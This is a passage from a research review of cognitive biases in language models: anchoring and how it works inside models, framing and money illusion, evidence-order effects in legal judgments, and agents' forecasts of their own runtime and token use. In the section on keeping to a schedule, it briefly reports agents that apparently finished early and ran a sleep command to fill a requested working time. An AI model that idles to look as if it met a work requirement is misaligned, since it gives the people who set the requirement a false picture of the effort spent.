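Knowledge probably explains more. Lou and Sun asked about future events, whose outcomes a model can't simply recall. SynAnchors consists mainly of factual questions, and larger models have learned more of the answers. A larger model could therefore anchor less on SynAnchors even if it handles irrelevant numbers the same way. The result for gpt-oss-120b fits this explanation, since Bose found that anchors don't affect the same model's answers about facts it has learned, but that it repeats them when asked about invented quantities.

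How easily an anchor moves a model's estimate may depend on how confident the model is, whether or not it is right. Owusu and Feldman studied this in *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (2026). *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) summarizes their finding that models can resist an anchor when confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when accurate. Testing whether a model's usual answer is correct is therefore not enough to predict whether a number in the prompt will move that answer.

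By the earlier rule for combining two uncertain estimates, a confident forecaster should barely change its estimate, even if the confidence is misplaced, but a random number should not affect the estimate at any level of confidence. Qwen3-8B's index of 0.946 would follow from the rule if the variance of the model's own estimate were more than 17 times that of the random hint. More likely, the model repeats numbers from the prompt when it has no firm answer.

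The evidence suggests that irrelevant numbers have little effect on current models' answers about facts they know. There is much less evidence about quantities they are unsure of, which include nearly everything people want forecasts of. To test this directly, researchers could add Jhang's random and reliable numbers to questions like Lou and Sun's, using new events each time.

### How the number reaches the answer

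Researchers need a model's probabilities or internal activity to study how anchoring works, but companies rarely provide these for their best systems. This work has therefore so far used small open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

An anchor can change a model's probabilities without changing its most likely answer. Suppose a model gives "30" a 60% chance and "50" a 40% chance, for an expected value of 38. If a high anchor shifts these chances to 52% and 48%, the expected value rises to 39.6, but the most likely answer is still "30". A researcher who records only the most likely answer would find no anchoring.

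Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured how anchors shift the estimates of six models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. The questions resemble the one in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, with anchors 55 points apart. One example is what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and took the expected value. He used the original question about African countries only as a check, because the models' training data may have included text about it.

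The models' expected values were mostly higher with the higher anchor. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across models was 7.17 points, compared with 20 points in the original human experiment. Dividing each shift by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives an anchoring index of 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for humans. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from one question and the models' figure from five others.

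Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the anchor itself contributes, using a method from game theory called the Banzhaf value. The prompt has four parts: a scene, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. The method deletes parts in every possible combination and records how much adding the anchor changes the log-probability of a given answer:

β = (1/8) × Σ [v(S with the anchor) − v(S)]

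Here S is one of the eight possible combinations of the other three parts, and v is the log-probability of the answer given the parts that remain. A positive β means the anchor, on average, makes that answer more likely.

This contribution did not always change in the same direction as the estimates. In GPT-Neo-125M, a high anchor often raised the expected value while the anchor's average contribution fell. This can happen because Valencia-Clavijo averages β over all 101 answers, from 0% to 100%. If a high anchor doubled the probability of every answer, the average β could rise by 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), but the expected value would stay the same, since it depends only on the answers' relative probabilities. An average over all the answers therefore doesn't show whether the anchor raises the probability of high answers more than that of low ones, which we would need to know to explain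 its effect on the estimate.

Other methods change the model's internal activations. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and the numbers each layer computes are called activations. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two versions of a prompt, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check how much the output changes. If copying a few activations restores the original answer, those activations carry information that affects that answer.

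Huang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B on ten questions where the model had anchored. The activations for the anchor and for the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and they did not clearly matter more than those for the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens early in the model's processing, but ten questions and one model are a narrow basis for that conclusion.

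Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman looked for the connections that carry the effect, in two versions each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One version had only pretraining and the other had also had post-training. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the true value and both anchors. A sentence about a slot machine put one of the anchors in the prompt, and the control prompt had a string of Xs in its place. They measured

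m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor's option

where the scores are the model's raw preferences before it converts them to probabilities. The number in the prompt lowered m on average in all four models, so the anchor became a stronger competitor to the right answer. Expected values also moved toward the anchor. The post-trained Qwen model moved furthest, by 14% of the range of options after a low anchor and 20% after a high one.

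They then ranked the connections between the model's components by their estimated contribution to the change in m. To check a ranking, they ran the control prompt, kept the activations along the top-ranked connections, and replaced all other activations with those from the anchored prompt. If m stays close to its control value, the connections they kept account for most of the effect.

Averaged over sets of different sizes, the best method for ranking connections recovered 92% to 97% of the gap in m, while the equivalent method for ranking whole components recovered 60% to 71%. The effect therefore seems to depend on particular connections between components rather than on a few "biased" components. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors, and the connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other.

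The connections worked less reliably when transferred between the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model. For low anchors in the pretrained Qwen model, the top 5% of its own connections recovered 92% of the gap, but the top 5% from the post-trained version recovered only 29%. The important connections were also in earlier layers in Llama than in Qwen, where they were in the middle to late layers, so Huang and colleagues' finding about early layers may be specific to Llama.

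It is also unclear how much of this is anchoring in the psychological sense. Because the anchor is one of the options, a general tendency to repeat numbers from the prompt would also lower m. Anchoring on 49 should make an answer of 45 more likely too, while copying should favor only 49. Removing the anchor from the options would help separate the two. m is also a poor guide to the post-trained Llama model's estimates, since the change in m had a correlation of only 0.18 with the shift in expected value after high anchors.

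### Where anchoring and focusing part

Under one psychological explanation, the selective accessibility model that Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997, anchoring is much like a focusing illusion. People who consider whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords think of reasons why it might. They then give those reasons too much weight in their own estimate because the reasons are still on their minds. An older explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, which they could do without thinking about fjords.

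Huang and colleagues suggest selective accessibility only as a partial analogy for models. They found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the model did not anchor, but mentioning the number does not show that the model searched for evidence one-sidedly. A better test would be whether the reasoning contains more arguments for a large number of fjords after a high anchor than after a low one.

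The slot-machine experiments are harder to explain as focusing, because the number 114 doesn't draw attention to anything about pelicans. An anchor pulls estimates toward a particular value, raising those below it and lowering those above it. Focusing exaggerates the effect of a factor, so a model that dwells on a long commute may predict lower and lower satisfaction without approaching any number in the prompt. Any shift toward a random number is an error, but showing that a model overrates a commute requires data on people's lives.

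A single question can produce both anchoring and a focusing illusion. In Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião's income survey, respondents read that marriage was worth 4.6 points just before they predicted that a raise would bring them 6.8 points. If the 4.6 affected their answers as strongly as the wheel of fortune did, with an anchoring index of 0.36, they would have said about 8.0 without it, since 0.64 × 8.0 + 0.36 × 4.6 is about 6.8. Anchoring would then have hidden part of their focusing error, and the weight ratio would be 8 instead of 7. This calculation is only an illustration, because the marriage figure also showed respondents how to use the scale. A researcher who tests a model for focusing should still keep numbers out of the text that draws attention to the factor, or vary them separately.

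## Framing: the same facts described differently

Unlike an anchor, which adds a number to a prompt, a frame only changes how the prompt describes the same facts. It can still direct attention, for instance toward the people who die instead of those who survive, and *Framing Matters* (2026) links framing effects in people partly to selective attention. Models also often change their answers with the frame, in some experiments by far more than people do. Reasoning before answering seems to reduce the effect for gambles, but less so for advice about success and failure rates.

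### Three ways to reword a fact

Risky-choice framing describes the same options in terms of either gains or losses. In the best-known example, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to prefer the certain program. They lean toward the gamble when the same programs are described by deaths, so that 400 people die for certain or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the average answer rose from 2.85 with the first wording to 3.84 with the second, on a six-point scale where 6 is a strong preference for the gamble.

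Attribute framing describes a single property in positive or negative terms. For example, a surgeon can say that an operation has a 90% success rate or a 10% failure rate.

Amounts of money can be nominal (the number of dollars) or real (what the dollars buy). A 5% raise in a year with 4% inflation increases what a salary buys by about 1% (1.05/1.04 ≈ 1.0096). Someone who prefers that raise to a 2% raise without inflation shows money illusion.

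A consistent judge gives the same answer under both descriptions because each follows from the other by arithmetic. If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. Consistency doesn't require any particular choice, and someone who always gambles is as consistent as someone who never does.

The choice of words, like an anchor, can be a hint. A surgeon who mentions the 10% failure rate may mean it as a warning, and a user who asks an agent to find the bugs in its code implies that there are some.

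### Lives saved and lives lost

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models that answered without reasoning first. Each of the four scenarios put 600 people, $600,000 or 600 other units at risk, and was worded once as a gain and once as a loss. In some versions, the model could also read up to four of seven cards with details such as costs, timing and the worst case. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model chose the safe option under the gain wording than under the loss wording.

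| Model | No cards | Up to four cards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |

Adding cards with more information mostly removed the framing effect, but the models may have been just as sensitive to wording as before. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, and the models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time under the gain wording. An extra reason to play safe could therefore raise that share only a little, but could raise the share under the loss wording a lot, which would shrink the gap. Adding cards also changed the format of the prompt.

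Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students opened at most one card before deciding, the gap was 19 points, smaller than any model's gap without cards. This comparison is rough, because the students saw the gain and loss wordings with different topics and always saw the gain wording first.

Reasoning models may be less sensitive to framing. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which conversational models were sensitive to the frame and reasoning models were not. This fits Bose's finding that gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect unless the prompt named the experiment.

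### Success rates and failure rates

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models for advice in 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. A scenario might give a treatment an "80% chance of success" or a "20% chance of not succeeding". Each model recommended for or against the action, or answered "uncertain".

The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases, but it switched the recommendation between yes and no in only 0.6%. The most common change was for a model that was uncertain under the success wording to advise against the action under the failure wording. GPT-4o mini changed its recommendation most often (63%) and Qwen3-VL-235B least often (22%). Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each changed theirs in about a third of cases, so reasoning evidently doesn't remove this kind of framing effect.

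The failure wording also raised the models' risk ratings, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The increase was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 when it was 80%. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers to the two wordings differed much more than repeated answers to the same wording, so random variation doesn't explain the effect. Putting the probability into a standard form reduced how often the recommendation changed, from 34.2% to 6.7%.

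*More or Less Wrong* (2025) found that wording biases models even in simple numeric comparisons, where the correct answer is "more", "less" or "equal". One could defend some of the changes above as a response to what the user seems worried about, but that defense is weaker when the question has a correct answer.

### Preferences and beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) compare framing with many other biases. They asked 12 models from four families 16 questions from psychology, and each model answered each question 100 times. Six questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay. The other ten concern beliefs, and include tests of anchoring, the conjunction error and the neglect of base rates.

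Bini and colleagues classified each answer as rational, human-like (the most common human error) or other. Rational beliefs follow Bayes' rule, and rational preferences follow expected utility theory, in which a person values each final outcome, weights each value by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total.

Their closest question to a framing test has two versions. In one, a person has received $1,000 and chooses between $500 more for certain and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the other, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both are choices between $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. If u is the value of an amount of money, the certain option is better in both versions when

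u(1,500) > ½u(1,000) + ½u(2,000)

and worse in both when the inequality is reversed. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the certain gain but gambled to avoid the loss in all 100 of their answers, as most people do. Llama 3 70B took the certain option in both versions every time. Each prompt contained both versions, so the inconsistency was in plain view, although the instructions said to treat them separately.

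The table shows the results for the largest model in each family.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Bini and colleagues then compared these four models with an older and a smaller one from each family. Newer and larger models had less rational preferences but more rational beliefs. The changes are in percentage points.

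| Comparison | Rational preferences | Human-like preferences | Rational beliefs | Human-like beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger instead of smaller | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

They suggest that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power make beliefs more accurate. Contamination of the training data could produce the same split if textbooks mostly give the correct answers to the belief questions but people's usual choices for the preference questions. The size comparison is also questionable for OpenAI's models, because it treats GPT-4o as a smaller GPT-4 although OpenAI has not published either model's size. None of the 12 models is a reasoning model, and all date from 2022 to 2024.

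Two further tasks are less familiar. In one, models saw a chart of a random series and forecast its next values. The series followed

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + noise

where ρ is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next period. Suppose μ is 0, ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50. The best forecast is 10, but someone who acts as if ρ were 0.6 forecasts 30. People overestimate ρ in this way, and so did the smaller models. The larger models were close to the true value for the next period but overestimated it five periods ahead. Telling them the form of the equation made their forecasts worse, which it doesn't do to people's.

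In the other task, models decided how much to invest in a stock after seeing its price chart. People invest more when the visually striking days had high returns. Bini and colleagues report that larger models depend more on these days, as people do, but their results are weak evidence for an effect of visual attention. Of the three large models tested, only Claude 3 Opus showed an effect in the human direction on the main measure of striking days. The smaller GPT and Gemini models showed a slight effect in the opposite direction, and the effect in the larger ones was about zero.

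Attempts to correct the models' answers helped modestly at best. Asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs. Asking it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share for preferences by 3.9 points. On three questions about gains, losses and probabilities, Bini and colleagues also added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor prompt, but this brought no improvement. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's research, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points. Bini and colleagues attribute this drop to information overload. Another possibility is that the summary showed the models how people usually answer, as naming the experiment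 seems to have done in Bose's study.

### Nominal and real money

Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025), in *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, repeated a 1997 study on six newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered twelve scenarios ten times.

In one scenario, Ann gets a 2% raise with no inflation and Barbara gets a 5% raise with 4% inflation. In another, Adam sells a house for 23% less than he paid after prices fell by 25%, while Carl sells his for 23% more after prices rose by 25%. The table shows how often models and people gave the answer based on real or current values.

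| Question | Answer by real value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is better off in economic terms? | Ann | 98% | 71% |
| Who is more likely to leave for another job? | Barbara | 82% | 35% |
| Who is happier? | Ann | 47% | 36% |
| Who made the best house sale? | Adam | 98% | 37% |
| What does it cost you to drink a wine you bought for $20 that now sells for $75? | $75 | 97% | 20% |
| All prices and incomes rise by 25%. Are you as likely to buy an armchair? | Yes | 67% | 55% |
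| Are you as likely to sell a desk? | Yes | 65% | 42% |
| Who made the better book sale? | Joe | 23% | 13% |
| Which of two firms has more morale problems? | Neither | 33% | 43% |
| Which firm's editor is more likely to leave? | Neither | 25% | 38% |

The models did best on questions about economic value, except for one about book sales. Tom's store bought books for $20, and he sells them for $44. Joe's store bought the same books a year later for $22, because of 10% inflation, and he sells them for $45. If both sales happen at the same time, the two costs are equal in real terms, so Joe's higher price makes his the better sale. Most models and people chose Tom, whose nominal profit is a dollar higher.

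The last two questions compare a 1% raise without inflation to a 10% raise with 9% inflation. Models were less likely than people to treat these as equivalent, and mostly predicted trouble at the firm with the smaller nominal raise.

Only one scenario describes the same options in different ways. In it, a company can sell computers in two years at a fixed price of $1,200 or at whatever the market price is then. The models chose the market price every time when the options were described in real terms, but 60% of the time when they were described in nominal terms. People chose it 81% and 59% of the time. The wording therefore changed the models' rate by 40 percentage points and people's by 22, even though the models chose the market price, which is safer in real terms, at least as often as people did under both descriptions.

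Ciganovic and colleagues report only results pooled across the six models, so a 60% share could mean that the models disagreed with each other or that each model's answers varied. Some answers named money illusion or cited the 1997 study, so training-data contamination probably contributed to the results.

### The size of human framing effects

Researchers who want to use models in place of survey respondents need the models to show framing effects of the same size as people do, and in the same circumstances. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people chat with a bot before making a choice. Some chats were easy, while others were mentally demanding and required participants to work out comparisons and memorize details. The choices tested three kinds of framing and the status quo bias, a preference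 for whichever option is presented as the current arrangement. Models then predicted each participant's choice from their demographic details and chat transcript.

The table compares framing effects in people and in GPT-4.1 when the model was told only that it was a participant in a study. The unit is Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two shares. If the shares are equally far from 50%, an h of 0.73 means 32% against 68%, and an h of 2.45 means 3% against 97%.

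| Framing | People, easy chat | People, demanding chat | GPT-4.1, easy chat | GPT-4.1, demanding chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | 0.21 | 0.73 | 1.77 | 2.45 |
| Attribute (distance in miles or minutes) | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Goal (public transit as good for the environment) | 0.23 | 0.57 | 2.22 | 1.98 |

GPT-4.1's effects were larger than people's in every case, up to about ten times as large. It did reproduce the rise in risky-choice framing after a demanding chat, but not the rise in goal framing. (The goal frame also adds a fact about the environment, so it isn't purely a change of description.)

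Pilli and Nallur also checked whether each model showed a significant bias in the same cases as people, across six problems and two kinds of chat. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 mini matched people in 83% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 75%, GPT-5 mini in 67% and GPT-5 in 33%. After a demanding chat, GPT-4.1 changed in roughly the same direction as people (a correlation of 0.60) and GPT-5 changed in the opposite direction (−0.77). With only six problems, neither correlation is significant by the usual standard.

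GPT-5 must have shown some biases where people did not. People showed a significant bias in half of the cases, so a model with no biases would have matched them 50% of the time, and GPT-5 matched them less often than that. Being less biased than people therefore can't fully explain why GPT-5 matched them badly.

Telling GPT-4.1 to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" made it biased in 11 of the 12 cases, including an investment problem where people showed almost no effect. When Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies in the transcripts with random text, the accuracy of the models' individual predictions hardly changed, so the models apparently learned little from the chats about which people were easily swayed.

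### Matching people and judging well

Suppose a company wants to know how employees will react to two descriptions of the same pension plan. If the wording changes the decisions of 20% of employees, a model's predictions should change by 20 percentage points. But when an employee asks the model whether to join the plan, its advice shouldn't depend on the wording at all. A framing effect as large as GPT-4.1's in risky choices is too large for either purpose.

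The money questions mix the two goals. A model that says Ann is better off but Barbara is happier may be right about both, because Barbara may have money illusion herself. Ciganovic and colleagues count the second answer as a sign of money illusion in the model, but it could equally be a good prediction about people. Data on how happy people are after such raises could show whether it is, but the 1997 answers only show what other people guessed.

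A single model could both predict choices and recommend them if it distinguished between the two tasks. Experiments should therefore specify which task the model is being given. Pilli and Nallur told models to answer as participants, while Zhang and colleagues asked for recommendations, so the same framing effect could be a success in the first study but would be a failure in the second.

### The order of evidence

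The order of evidence can direct attention even when the wording stays the same. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, presented in either order. The models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), either once at the end or after each part. The human ratings used for comparison came from an earlier study of judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and people without legal training.

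| Rater | When they rated | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | At the end | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | After each part | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | At the end | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | After each part | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | At the end | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | After each part | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

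All three models gave higher final ratings when the incriminating part came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. By Bayes' rule, the order should make no difference. For example, if the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, and the incriminating part multiplies them by 4 while the exonerating part halves them, the odds end at 2 to 1 in either order.

This comes closer to a focusing illusion than most framing results, because the same evidence gets a different weight depending on where it appears. The cause could still be something other than attention. Bessis and colleagues note that later statements in ordinary text often serve as updates or conclusions, so a model may treat the last part as more authoritative. Telling the model that the order was random would help separate these explanations.

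The extra rating increased the order effect in people and in both models. In GPT-4o, but not in people, it also raised the final rating under both orders. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may anchor on its own first rating. That could explain the rise when the incriminating part comes first. But when it comes last, the first rating follows exonerating evidence and is presumably low, so anchoring should lower the final rating.

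They also tried three changes to the instructions: telling the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating from the details of the case. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, while the other two instructions made no significant difference. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points, and neither of the other instructions reduced it.

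## Agents' forecasts of the time, cost and success of their own work

AI agents show only part of the planning fallacy, the human tendency to be too optimistic about one's own work. They tend to underestimate how many tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) their work will use, and to overestimate their chance of success. But the newest agents mostly finish sooner than they forecast, so no single explanation fits their errors about time, token use and success.

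### Time: forecasts that are too long

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding a whole program. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in the Codex harness, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code. In one session, the agent read a task and forecast how many minutes it would need. In another, it did the task with no time limit while a timer ran outside its workspace.

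| Agent | Forecasts too high | Median forecast | Median runtime | Typical miss | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8× | about 3× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9× | 1.4× |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6× | 1.3× |

The typical miss treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so a forecast four times too high and one four times too low both count as 4×. In the last column, such errors cancel out. In Buehler and colleagues' thesis study, by contrast, the average forecast was only about 60% of the average actual time.

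A forecaster can overestimate by the same factor on every task, or give nearly the same answer whatever the task. To tell these errors apart, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

log(forecast) = α + β log(runtime) + error

which makes the forecast roughly a constant times runtime^β. If β is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to runtimes, and α captures any constant overestimate. If β is near 0, forecasts hardly depend on the runtime and are compressed toward a middle value. The table shows two made-up forecasters who both predict 60 minutes for a 20-minute task.

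| Actual runtime | Constant overestimate (β = 1) | Compression (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 6 min | 38 min |
| 20 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| 200 min | 600 min | 95 min |

The second forecaster's prediction for the longest task is less than half the actual time. Someone who tested only long tasks would mistake this for the planning fallacy.

The three agents are much closer to the first forecaster. The slope β was 0.89 for Sol and Fable 5.1 and 1.12 for Astra, so Sol's error is mainly a steady threefold overestimate. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were closer to the second forecaster. In a preliminary study, they rebuilt programs from compiled versions and documentation, and both tended to forecast about an hour and a half whatever the program, with slopes of 0.24 and 0.19 respectively. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated only because its runs lasted 85 minutes on average.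 GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its similar forecasts were about four times too high.

The newer agents may have improved less than these slopes suggest. The 222 tasks vary far more than the program-rebuilding tasks, so an agent that only recognizes the type of task will still predict longer times for longer tasks. Doing that is easier than telling apart two tasks of similar length.

### Difficulty mistaken for duration

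In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models which of two tasks would take them longer. The study used 68 short tasks, such as writing code, summarizing a document or telling a story. On random pairs the models were nearly always right, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other. On 26 pairs chosen to be difficult, the four models' accuracy was between 46% and 58%, about what guessing would produce.

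In 11 of the difficult pairs, the task that Garikaparthi had labeled harder took less time. For example, a hard task about a medical report took 15.1 seconds, while an easy short story took 22.2. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of the 11 pairs. The prompt included the task descriptions but not the labels, so GPT-5 apparently predicted that whichever task sounded harder would take longer.

There were only 11 pairs, and in four of them the two times differed by less than 8%. GPT-4o got six of the 11 right, so the result for GPT-5 may not apply to models in general.

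When the models estimated in seconds how long each task would take, GPT-5 overestimated by a median factor of 6.1 and GPT-4o by 3.6. OLMo3-7B, a small open model, overestimated easy tasks by a factor of 1.8 but forecast only 39% of the actual time for very hard tasks. Its forecasts had no significant correlation with its runtimes. Forecasts that barely vary with the task will be too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. This compression explains the pattern, which resembles the planning fallacy, without any optimism about plans.

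Forecasts can also become more accurate without the model getting better at forecasting. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high cut its median overestimate from 7.8× to 3.8×, mostly because the work took longer. Qwen3-8B, a small model, underestimated its time, so longer work made its forecasts less accurate. Its reasoning mode made its output three to five times as long, but its forecasts didn't account for this and fell from 0.78 to 0.59 of the actual time.

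In a small test with tools, GPT-4o completed only two of six tasks. Four of its runs ended after 609 to 616 seconds, which suggests that they hit a time limit, and GPT-4o had underestimated the time for three of those four. An agent that gets stuck can easily exceed its forecast, even if its forecasts are usually too long.

Overestimates can have a similar cause, because an agent decides when to stop. Unlike Buehler's students, who had to hand in a finished thesis, it can stop with the work incomplete. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's preliminary studies, Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes regardless of how complex the program was. If a program needed an hour and Sol stopped after 30 minutes, a forecast of an hour would count as a twofold overestimate, even though it was correct for completing the task. Early stopping probably accounts for only part of the error, because scores rose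 on only about a quarter of tasks when the researchers asked agents to work much longer, typically 16 times the shortest requested time.

### Keeping to a schedule without being able to forecast one

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added a sentence to the task telling the agent how long to work, such as a full 5 minutes or 2 hours. Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, Sol 39% and Fable 5.1 only 4%. Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, compared with 2.9 when it forecast its own runtime. Fable 5.1 made the most accurate forecasts of the three but was the worst at keeping to a requested time. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times longer.

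The two skills differ because an agent can keep to a requested time by checking a clock, without knowing how much work the task involves. It can also finish early and wait. In 14 of 158 Astra runs with usable transcripts, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep.

Agents also seem to rely on time cues in the session record to estimate how long a finished task took. With the full session available, including timestamps and the running times of commands, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without the time cues, that rose to 5.38. Fable 5.1 and Astra were off by a factor of about 2.6 without the cues. Agents have no such record when they forecast how long a task will take.

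People who commit the planning fallacy ignore how long their earlier tasks took, but these agents didn't have that information, because they forecast each task in a fresh session without a list of their earlier runtimes. Malberg and colleagues' prompts, by contrast, stated how late similar projects had run.

### Are agents quoting human working times?

Pretraining text contains many statements about how long work takes people and, at least until recently, few about how long it takes an AI agent. A model asked to forecast its own time on a task might therefore give the time a person would need, which would usually be too long. If it did only that, its forecasts for itself and for a person should be the same.

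Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in 4,100 sessions with Sol and an earlier model, Fable 5. They asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's forecasts were about four times as long for a person as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Changing "complete" to "finish" in the question shifted the answers by only about 10%, so small changes in wording don't explain the difference. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a large program, Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person.

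The models therefore don't simply repeat human times, but a weaker version of the explanation could still be right: they may start from the human time and shorten it too little, as in the older account of anchoring. On short tasks neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person, and on long tasks both predicted that they would be about ten times faster. In the same early studies, forecasts were closest to the truth on the longest tasks, which is consistent with this explanation.

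This explanation of where the starting point comes from is still a guess. A better test would use tasks with measured human times and check whether a model's overestimate of its own time grows in proportion to its speed advantage over people. Garikaparthi also attributes the overestimates to human-scale durations, but didn't ask the models to estimate how long people would take.

### Cost: tokens the forecast leaves out

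Agents are more optimistic about how many tokens they will use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models forecast their token use on 500 real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Before forecasting, the agent could read the code and run existing tests, but it was not allowed to fix the bug. It estimated the tokens for each phase of the work, such as first reading, debugging and verification. The researchers compared these forecasts with the average token use of four separate attempts by the same model to fix the bug.

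All eight models underestimated their token use. Their forecasts also ranked the tasks poorly. The highest correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Part of this imprecision is unavoidable, because the most expensive of the four runs on a bug typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. But this random variation doesn't explain why the forecasts were too low. Two older Claude models also used more than twice as many tokens on forecasting a task as on doing it.

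The error was largest for input tokens, the text that the model reads. Simple arithmetic suggests why. At each step, the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, so the model reads early text again and again. If each step adds c tokens, then n steps use

c(1 + 2 + … + n) = cn(n + 1)/2

input tokens. With 2,000 tokens per step, 50 steps add only 100,000 tokens of new text but use 2.55 million input tokens. An agent that imagines 25 steps and gets everything else right will forecast 650,000, about a quarter of the true figure. Leaving out half the steps therefore removes about three quarters of the input tokens.

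The agents may have left out mostly repeated work. Bai and colleagues found that the more expensive runs on a bug contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. In the more expensive models, about half of all file actions were repeats. A plan that lists "debugging" and "verification" can look complete without accounting for these repeats. This may be why listing the phases didn't prevent underestimation, although the researchers didn't test a version without the list.

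The prompt also contained a worked example that ended in a forecast of 1.25 million input tokens. To test whether this number pulled the forecasts down, Bai and colleagues removed the example for two models that could still follow the instructions without it. Those models' forecasts became even lower and less correlated with actual use, so if the number acted as an anchor, it improved the forecasts.

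Human working times would have been a poor basis for these forecasts. Experts had estimated how long a developer would take to fix each bug, and these estimates were only weakly related to the agents' token use. On 6.7% of the bugs estimated to take under 15 minutes, the agents used more tokens than they did on the average bug estimated to take over an hour.

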